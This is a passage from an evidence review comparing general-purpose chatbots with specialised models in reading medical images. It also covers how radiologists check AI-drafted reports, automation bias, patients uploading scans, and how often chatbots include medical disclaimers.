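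There is even less evidence on darker skin. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Every patient in the melanoma study had type I, II or III skin, and 82% had type II, so the study's accuracy figures don't apply to people with brown or black skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only six of 18 studies of skin-lesion AI gave results by skin tone. The systems it covered were image classifiers, so those six studies don't show how a chatbot performs. There appears to be no fair comparison of chatbots with specialised models across skin tones, for either diagnosis or description.

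### Retinal photographs and scans

Eye research offers a more direct comparison, though on a very narrow question. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, from photographs of the retina. They used 516 photographs from an Indian collection, 348 of which showed the disease. They then repeated the test on a second collection, keeping the same mix of diseased and normal eyes for the models that take written prompts.

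| Model | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| MedSigLIP, fine-tuned | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| EyeCLIP, fine-tuned | 85.8% | 72.8% |
| RETFound, fine-tuned | 77.1% | Not a useful classifier |

The last three models classify images and don't write text. MedSigLIP is MedGemma's image encoder used on its own, and the other two are built for eye images. All three had trained on other photographs from the first collection, which gave them an advantage there, but it largely disappeared on the second. RETFound flagged nearly everyone in the second collection as diseased, so its specificity was 0.8%.

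Gemini and MedGemma were similarly accurate on the first collection of eye photographs, but MedGemma was more accurate on the second. GPT-5.2 almost never called a healthy eye diseased on the first collection (specificity 99.6%), but judging by its accuracy, it missed about a third of the diseased eyes. Its accuracy on the second collection was 61.0%, lower than the 67% it would have scored by calling every eye diseased.

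Adding five labelled example photographs to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the first collection by 3.6 points but lowered Gemini's by 3.4. *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models* (Ayhan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same photographs, compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, given such examples, with a fine-tuned RETFound. According to Nouyed and colleagues' summary, Gemini came close to the specialised models when the prompts were carefully designed.

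General models have done worse on other eye conditions. GPT-4o was less accurate than both a specialised network and ophthalmologists at detecting a swollen optic disc, according to *Exploring AI's Potential in Papilledema Diagnosis to Support Dermatological Treatment Decisions*. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a survey, describes a test set of about 21,900 eye images, including photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans. The vision-language models tested performed close to chance on glaucoma, and one reported signs of the disease in a photograph of a cat's eye.

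None of this measures how well a model describes an eye. *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) did examine written text, and reports an 8.5% rate of serious hallucinations even when its own system checked statements against a database of eye disease. No fair comparison seems to exist between a current chatbot's descriptions of retinal scans and a specialised model's.

### CT and MRI: operating the viewer and finding the lesion

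CT tests have usually used selected images too. The Pathologist's *Which Generative AI Model is the Best Diagnostician?* (2025) summarises a test on 100 single slices, selected to show typical features of lung nodules, from LIDC, a public collection of chest CT scans. GPT-4V agreed with experts 75% of the time on whether the nodule was benign or malignant. BiomedCLIP, the image-matching model from HalluCXR, did poorly at free text even after fine-tuning.

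Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, set a harder task with scans from the same collection. They gave ten general models control of a working radiology viewer, where the models could scroll through slices, change the contrast, draw outlines and submit reports. The benchmark has 655 tasks on chest CT and breast MRI. Some come in two versions, one in which a simulated detector supplies the finding and one in which the model has to work from the images. The table shows scores for the finished work, where 1 is perfect.

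| Model | Outline a nodule, with detector | Outline a nodule, from images | Breast MRI report, with detector | Breast MRI report, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

All ten models scored at least 89% for carrying out the steps in the software, such as calling the right tool with sensible settings, even when they outlined the wrong thing. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness is in reading the image.

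The outlining tasks were easier than they sound because the instructions named the slice or range of slices containing the nodule, yet the models still couldn't find it there. The scoring is strict, however. It divides the area of overlap between the two outlines by the total area they cover, so a circle of exactly the right size whose centre is off by one radius scores only 0.24. Gemini 3 Flash's average of 0.25 may therefore include some near misses, but Claude's 0.02 and GPT-5.4's 0.03 are too low to include many.

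Models had to search for new lesions on follow-up scans, and every model scored near zero. Claude scored higher on breast MRI reports, at 0.64, but the form has only a few fields, their answers are predictable, and a nearly correct severity category gets partial credit. Maksudov and colleagues warn that a model can score fairly well by guessing the usual values.

One suggestion is that a specialised model should find the lesions while a general one handles the rest of the workflow. *ABRA* doesn't test that arrangement properly, because its simulated detector is always right and the outlining task only requires copying the detector's output. A real detector makes mistakes, and the general model would have to notice them despite being poor at reading images itself. The benchmark also included no specialised models.

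*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared older and newer chatbots on 106 multiple-choice questions about brain and spine imaging. Expert neuroradiologists averaged 91.5%. GPT-5 scored about 68% and Gemini 2.5 about 70%, better than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 and similar to trainee radiologists in some comparisons. The questions used selected images from Radiopaedia, a public teaching site, so the chatbots may have seen some of the cases in training.

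Chatbots with higher average scores didn't always answer more consistently. A chatbot could get 72 of the 106 questions right on each of two runs and still change ten answers from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Its average would stay the same, but 20 patients would have received a different answer.

This study included no specialised model either, and RadLE's mixture of CT, MRI and X-ray cases has the same limits as a test of description. The closest to a direct comparison on whole scans is still Yuan and colleagues' automatic scoring of CT reports, in which their own model, ClinFusion, scored highest on chest scans and Gemini 3 Flash on abdominal ones. No comparable test of MRI reports from both kinds of model has appeared.

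### Hallucination scores by specialty

ClinMM-Bench uses the same method across fields, which allows a rough comparison between them. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, turned 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images into conversations. A model receives the patient's history, test results and images in stages, and revises its diagnosis as it goes.

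Software then breaks the model's reasoning into single statements and checks them against the reasoning in the case report. The hallucination score is the share of statements that the report's reasoning doesn't support. If two of the 20 statements in an answer are unsupported, the answer scores 0.10. HalluCXR would count that whole answer as a failure, so a model could score 0.10 here even with an error in every answer.

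| Specialty (cases) | Average of 15 models | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (679) | 0.175 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Internal medicine (23) | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.192 | 0.142 |
| Oncology (114) | 0.136 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Emergency medicine (23) | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
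| Ophthalmology (60) | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.123 | 0.101 |
| Dermatology (63) | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Neurology (98) | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Nephrology (29) | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.100 |

Radiology had the highest score for every model in the table. This fits the other evidence that reading images is the weak point, since the other specialties probably rely more on history and laboratory results. But the score covers all of a model's reasoning, and a statement copied correctly from the patient's history counts as supported. In one case of a bleeding brain malformation, a model invented cysts and the head of a tapeworm, and diagnosed a parasitic infection. Such an invention counts the same in the score as any other unsupported statement.

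The low hallucination scores also depend on how the software treats statements that are neither clearly right nor clearly unsupported. In radiology, 9.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's statements counted as hallucinations and 40.8% counted as valid under a separate measure, so about half fell into neither group. A stricter judge could have produced much higher scores.

The most useful comparison of the two kinds of model is between Gemma and MedGemma, its medically trained version. Cao and Peng's test with trick questions had no such control. Medical training lowered the hallucination score in all eight specialties at both model sizes, by an average of 0.064 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.020 for the 27-billion-parameter version. This is evidence that medical fine-tuning doesn't generally make a model hallucinate more, although Yang and colleagues didn't include questions designed to mislead.

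MedGemma didn't recover noticeably more of the facts in the reference reasoning than Gemma did. The larger MedGemma got only 6.6% of the diagnoses completely right, compared with 5.8% for the Gemma model it was built on and 33.9% for GPT-5. The three chatbots also had lower hallucination scores than the larger MedGemma in every specialty, except for GPT-5 in dermatology (0.090 against 0.086). Their lower scores may be due to their greater size.

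## What happens when clinicians check AI drafts

Hospitals and developers usually guard against wrong descriptions by having a clinician check each draft before anyone acts on it. How safe this is depends on the reviewer as much as on the model. A radiologist who catches every mistake can make a mediocre model safe, though not always worth using, but errors will reach the patient if the radiologist approves drafts at a glance. Yet most studies test the software alone, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). The few studies that have followed radiologists using drafts in live hospital work nearly all concern specialised models built into the reporting software.

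### Drafts in live use

The most detailed of these studies, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. Northwestern trained a model on its own films and reports to draft reports on plain X-rays of any part of the body. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 0.2 billion parameters. For each patient it receives the new film, one earlier film if there is one, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist on duty. It produces a draft in a median of three seconds, and the radiologist can open and edit the draft in the usual reporting program.

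The researchers compared 11,980 films that radiologists reported with a draft from the model, between November 2023 and April 2024, with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using it. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, though the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues who didn't use the model showed no change over the period, so it is unlikely that the whole department had simply become faster.

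The radiologists' changes to the AI draft amounted to 31% of its length in words on a typical chest film and 63% on other films, though some of the changes were surely a matter of taste.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, wording, or how often reports left something out or included something extraneous. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These results are reassuring, but they don't show that the two groups of reports were equally good. The reviewers agreed with one another only fairly well, and mistakes are corrected later only if somebody notices them. The study also wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open a draft, and may have done so more often on simple films. Several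 of the researchers, who built the model, report patents or patent applications.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether software could search the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt attention. The software ran for 11 weeks without clinicians seeing its alerts. It flagged 78 of 97,651 films, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of those. According to the radiologists' reports, 33 films met the study's definition of an urgent, unexpected case. The software flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7% (with so few cases, anything from about 56% to 85% is plausible), and its specificity was 99.9%. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain.

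The alerts came a median of 24 seconds after the film, while radiologists called the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. A preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home. The hospital had to call the patient back six hours later, so the faster alert would have mattered a great deal. But the final reports were the reference standard, so a pneumothorax that both the software and the radiologist missed would count as a correct negative.

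A trial in China went further by randomising the radiologists. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a version of DeepSeek's small general model Janus-Pro fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR and on films from 27 Chinese hospitals. Expert raters gave its unedited drafts 3.22 out of 5, compared with 1.72 for GPT-4o's. Six junior radiologists at three hospitals took part, three with drafts and three without. One radiologist from each group reported on each of the 297 patients' films, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them.

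Reports written with AI drafts scored 4.37 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.11 for those written without, and took 119.4 seconds instead of 146.6. For just 52.7% of patients, most of the five expert raters preferred the report written with a draft. Each group had only three radiologists, so one unusually careful or quick person could account for much of either difference. Chinese government research programmes funded the work, and the researchers, who also developed the model, declared no conflicts of interest.

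In a secondary result, the group with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, while the group without drafts diagnosed it in 36.4% of the same patients, a difference of about 56 diagnoses. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to change "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". The drafts may also have helped them see pneumonias they would have missed. But a draft doesn't make the film any clearer, and without CT or another independent test nobody can tell how many of the extra diagnoses were right. If many were wrong, the trial recorded automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion with too little checking, and the raters gave higher quality scores to the reports it affected.

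The largest apparent gain in accuracy was reported by Aidoc, the company that stands to benefit most from it. On 30 November 2026 Aidoc released results for First Read, an investigational system that drafts full reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary review of more than 20,000 cases, in which specialist radiologists graded reports on a version of the RADPEER scale without knowing which had involved First Read.

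| | With First Read | Without | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray, discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% |

In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports, which would still be a substantial benefit in a busy hospital. However, there appears to be no published paper behind the figures, so it is unclear who paid for the study, whether cases were randomly assigned to be read with First Read, and whether the same radiologists worked with and without it. If radiologists used First Read more on routine scans, or if the hospitals that adopted it early had better radiologists, the discrepancy rate would be lower with First Read even if the drafts made no difference.

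### Faster reading: trust or less checking?

Time saved on dictation is harmless, but it may not be if radiologists spend less time looking at the film. A study by Hong's group, which Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* summarises, shows how hard it is to tell which has happened. Five radiologists read 756 public chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, the Soombit.ai model that Hwang and colleagues tested. Between the start and the end of the experiment, their average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, and the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

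On the favourable reading, the radiologists learned where the model was dependable and stopped wasting effort there. On the unfavourable one, they got used to it and looked less hard. They may also simply have stopped rewriting sentences that were correct but not in their own style, which would have nothing to do with trust in the findings. The approval rate can't separate these explanations. Suppose that 70 of every 100 drafts are fine and 30 contain an error worth fixing:

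| | Good drafts approved | Faulty drafts approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Later, with earned trust | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Later, with reduced checking | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The total rises by the same amount in both cases, but twice as many faulty reports reach patients when radiologists check less. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to plant drafts with known errors, at the same rate early and late in the study, and count how many the radiologists approve. Eye tracking would also help, because a radiologist who has learned to trust the wording can still search the whole film. Hong's group wrote that the greater willingness to approve drafts "did not necessarily impact" the accuracy of the final reports, and called for prospective studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

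Much of the time saved may be clerical. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study by Khoobi and colleagues in which eight readers reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times. They first wrote free text, then filled in a structured form, and finally checked a form that an AI model had already filled in. The average time fell from 88.1 seconds to 37.3 and then to 25.0, so the form alone accounted for about four-fifths of the saving. Diagnostic accuracy improved only in the last session, and the least experienced readers gained most.

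All eight readers did the sessions in the same order, so some of the later improvement may be due to practice, although they had two weeks between sessions and no feedback. Six of the eight also said they had little trust in the model, which may have kept them alert. That caution may not last once a tool becomes part of the daily routine.

Radiologists also differ in how readily they accept AI suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68.4%, 65.8% and 40.7% of a vision-language model's suggestions while reporting chest X-rays. Even if a department requires a radiologist to review every draft, the amount of checking can therefore differ considerably between radiologists.

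### Experiments with wrong advice

The live studies show what happens when the model is mostly right. To measure automation bias, researchers instead give readers advice that is deliberately wrong. The best-known experiment on medical images is *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each case came with a grade that the radiologists were told an AI system had suggested. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the suggested grade was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases.

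In a newer experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used the same scale but gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases instead of images. Each description came with a cancer risk estimate labelled as AI-generated, which either fitted the case or was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how often readers graded the mammograms correctly in the first experiment and how often they chose the right next step for the patient in the second.

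| Readers | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Both comparisons are with readers who had correct advice rather than none, so part of each drop reflects the help that correct advice gave. Even so, the least experienced people were badly misled in both experiments. In the written cancer cases, a falsely low risk estimate cut early-stage trainees' correct decisions from 92% to 48%, based on 25 answers in each condition.

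The experiments disagree about how much experience protects against wrong suggestions. Advanced trainees almost entirely ignored the wrong estimates in the written cases, while very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The most likely reason is that the written cases already stated the findings. A trainee who reads "irregular mass with spiculated margins" knows that a low risk estimate can't be right. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide whether there is a mass and what its edges look like, and a suggestion can influence that judgement before any reasoning starts. The mammogram result is more relevant to AI drafts because checking a drafted report against a film is much closer to that task.

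Telling clinicians that a person wrote the advice wouldn't do much to protect them from its errors. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI system.

Planting so many errors makes automation bias easy to measure but exaggerates how often it would do harm with a good model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the mistakes were the model's own. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from a specialised model, which was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve of those 120 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is 10% of the assessments in which the model was wrong and 0.2% of all assessments.

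The two percentages answer different questions, and a hospital needs both. The overall rate of harm is roughly the model's error rate multiplied by the chance that a clinician who would otherwise have been right adopts the error:

- in this trial, 2.3% × 10% = 0.23%, or about 2 assessments in 1,000
- with a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and equally trusting clinicians, 30% × 10% = 3%, or 30 in 1,000

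Clinicians would probably trust the second model less, but only once they discovered that it was unreliable, which is hard to tell from fluent text.

An AI system's stated confidence also has a large influence on clinicians. Patel analysed decisions by 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR, a large experiment on chest X-rays, and found that the system's confidence was the main predictor of whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. When its confidence was above the median, the odds of such a recommendation were nearly 16 times as high. Much of this effect is appropriate, since a system tends to be most confident about obvious disease. But relying on confidence is dangerous with overconfident models, like those Byun and colleagues tested.

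### Advice from general-purpose chatbots

There seem to be no studies of a general-purpose chatbot drafting reports from images in live hospital work. The closest are experiments in which a chatbot suggests a diagnosis and explains it. The explanation adds a risk that a BI-RADS grade alone doesn't have.

Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues gave ten readers AI suggestions with written rationales on 100 chest cases. The same *Radiology* study found that chatbots did far better with experts' descriptions than with the images themselves. AuntMinnie reports that better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones, with an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting wrong ones. If a reader had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, that ratio would raise it to 63%. Readers with more expertise were less likely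 to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the same 50% to 35%. More confident readers were also less likely to accept them, but the effect was smaller.

Two cases show both effects. A 50-year-old woman's chest-wall lump was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The chatbot wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a different cancer, and supported it with an accurate-sounding account of the CT scan. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In the other case, a man had diabetes and a cough, and three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis. The chatbot correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with an excellent rationale, and all five then chose it. No simple rule would have served the readers well in both cases, because the chatbot gave a good explanation each time.

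Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which had seen the same CT or MRI images. The 20 cases came from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Radiologists who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. A diagnosis without reasoning added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possibilities added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

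Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their inference that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps radiologists to spot and correct its errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time if they had not, depending on whether the brief text that came with the diagnosis was accurate. The reasoning therefore neither protected them nor misled them further. The gain from showing reasoning probably came from GPT-4's correct answers, which were slightly more common with reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% without) and which radiologists may have believed more readily.

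The ranked lists did worst. Radiologists who received them matched GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors are trained to think in lists of possible diagnoses, and a ranked list should prompt them to consider the alternatives. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in only seven of the 20 cases, and was wrong in five and four cases in the other formats, so these percentages depend heavily on which cases it got wrong. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided.

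It might be safer for the radiologist to describe the images and for the chatbot only to reason about the description. In one experiment, 12 readers wrote down their findings on 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from what they had written. AuntMinnie reports that its accuracy closely tracked the quality of the descriptions. Because the chatbot works only from the description, it can't notice anything the reader overlooked.

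### Which errors a checker catches

The invented draft for the 68-year-old shows why some errors are easier to catch than others. It called the effusion "unchanged from the previous examination", which a radiologist can refute in seconds because the hospital's system lists no earlier film. The moderate effusion it reported on the left is almost as easy to check. The radiologist looks there, finds no fluid, and will probably notice the fluid on the other side. The enlarged heart takes a little more judgement, but mentioning it at least prompts the radiologist to check.

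When a draft leaves out a nodule, nothing in the text prompts the radiologist to look for it. To find it, the radiologist has to search the whole film as if the draft didn't exist, which is the work that the draft was supposed to shorten. A tidy report that already explains the patient's breathlessness can tempt the radiologist to stop early. Some evidence for this comes from computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites work in which the software's incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had identified correctly without it.

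Unwarranted certainty is hard to catch for a different reason. If a draft says "pneumonia" where the radiologist would have written "possible pneumonia", the film doesn't clearly contradict either version. This may explain the extra diagnoses in the Chinese trial.

None of these studies planted each kind of error in drafted reports and counted how many of each kind radiologists caught, so this ranking is partly inference. The Northwestern reviewers did look for omissions, and found no more of them in reports that had started as drafts. Errors may also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of the drafts from MAIRA-X, a report-writing model, and in 11.0% of radiologists' own reports. Only 1.3% of the drafts and 0.8% of the radiologists' reports had more than one omission.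 A reviewer might approve dozens of good drafts before reaching one that leaves out something important.

The simplest protection is for the radiologist to look at the film and form an opinion before opening the draft. This loses some of the time the draft saves, though perhaps not much if the draft mainly saves typing. A second program can also check the finished report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used commercial software that compares the signed report with the film and flags abnormalities the report doesn't mention. It flagged 21.1% of 25,104 cases, according to *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, but a radiologist confirmed a clinically relevant miss in fewer than 1% of all cases. That is more than 20 flags for every confirmed miss, so somebody has to screen the flags before they reach the radiologist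 who wrote the report.

Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, reviewed only the CT scans on which its radiologists disagreed with an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over 17 months the two agreed on about 98% of scans, and the tool was right in 23% of the disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. Reviewing one scan in 50 therefore uncovered about five radiologist errors for every 1,000 scans read, which is little work for what it finds. But the radiologists could see the tool's result as they worked, so if one of them accepted a mistake by the tool, the case would have counted as an agreement and the audit would have missed it.

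## Use by patients, approval and disclosure

None of these checks exists when a patient uploads a scan to a chatbot at home. The answer goes straight to the patient, who usually can't tell whether it matches the scan.

### Scans uploaded at home

No survey appears to have counted how many people upload their scans to chatbots. The closest figure comes from KFF, an American health policy research group, which polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 13% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool for advice. KFF didn't count images separately, so the share who have uploaded a scan is probably well below 13%.

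Asking about health in general is much more common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Of those users, 47% find the information very or extremely helpful and 5% find it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone whose chatbot missed a fracture may never find out. Use is lowest among people over 65, at 17%, although they tend to have more scans than younger people.

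Some patients upload the radiologist's report instead of the scan, which is a much easier task for a chatbot. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* describes a 77-year-old woman in Wisconsin who asked Claude to explain imaging results and felt better prepared for her appointment. The model in the *Radiology* study did much better with experts' descriptions than with images, so a patient who has both the report and the scan should probably paste in the report.

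The picture that reaches the chatbot is also poorer than the one the radiologist saw. Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which includes details of the patient and the examination and lets the viewer adjust the contrast. Chatbots take ordinary picture files. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to Claude's handling of images, a message on the company's website can hold 20 pictures, so a 300-slice CT scan would take 15 messages. Claude's newer models work with at most about 3.75 million pixels per image, half the number in a chest film of 3,000 by 2,500 pixels. Claude also doesn't receive the file's metadata, so it can't check the date or whose scan it is. If the upload fails, the chatbot may still give the patient a confident answer.

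### What the companies say about scans

The companies' written guidance is cautious. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* warns that ChatGPT isn't suitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans and shouldn't be used for medical advice. Anthropic states that Claude can analyse "general medical images" but isn't designed for complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI. It is unclear which of these categories includes a plain chest X-ray. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to developers who build on Gemini, prohibit using it in clinical practice or to give medical advice.

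However, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health section of ChatGPT, which accepts photos and files and can connect to American medical records. The company describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also promotes it for understanding recent test results and preparing for appointments. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of them probably do not know about a line in a help page on image uploads.

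Elon Musk invited people to send X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, partly so that it could learn to interpret them (Rogelberg, 2024, *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X*). He called Grok "already quite accurate", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Can Just Take a Picture...'*.

Uploading medical images to a chatbot also carries a privacy risk. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals and insurers but generally doesn't protect what a patient chooses to give a chatbot, as Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* reports. KFF found that 65% of people who had shared medical information with an AI tool were worried about the privacy of that information.

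### Have chatbots stopped warning people?

Patients are more likely to see a warning in a chatbot's answer than one on a help page. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots include such a warning. They sent 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, three times each, to about 14 models released between 2023 and 2025, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't replace one, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

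By their account, the share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. For written medical questions, it fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The figures for single models don't fit the headline number for images, however:

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34.0% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
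| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The 2023 rows average 20.0%, close to the reported 19.6%. The 2025 rows average 10.4%, about ten times the reported 1.05%, so the reported figure may have a misplaced decimal point. By these averages, the disclaimer rate roughly halved, and nearly all the 2025 disclaimers came from Gemini.

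Disclaimers have clearly become rarer in OpenAI's models. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o added one to 11.7% of its mammogram answers, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none. Disclaimers were more common on more alarming images, and GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category. If the model adds a disclaimer because of what it sees in the image, it is less likely to add one when it mistakes a cancer for normal tissue.

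Other studies have found far more disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on hip X-rays of the kind doctors take to monitor children with cerebral palsy, and defined disclaimers much as Sharma did. GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a broader definition and found a disclaimer or a referral to a doctor in 99% of answers to medical questions.

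Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also counted how often chatbots advised seeing a doctor. In November 2025 they asked ten chatbots about low back pain. The chatbots gave this advice in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The image test had five cases, and for three of them the chatbots had to write a radiology report, which doesn't normally contain advice to patients.

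The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Sharma's title. Several chatbots stopped describing themselves as unqualified when someone asked a bare question about a scan, but how often they give any warning depends heavily on how the person asks. Sharma's count also leaves out advice to have a doctor read the scan, which is arguably more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI.

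### When software is a medical device

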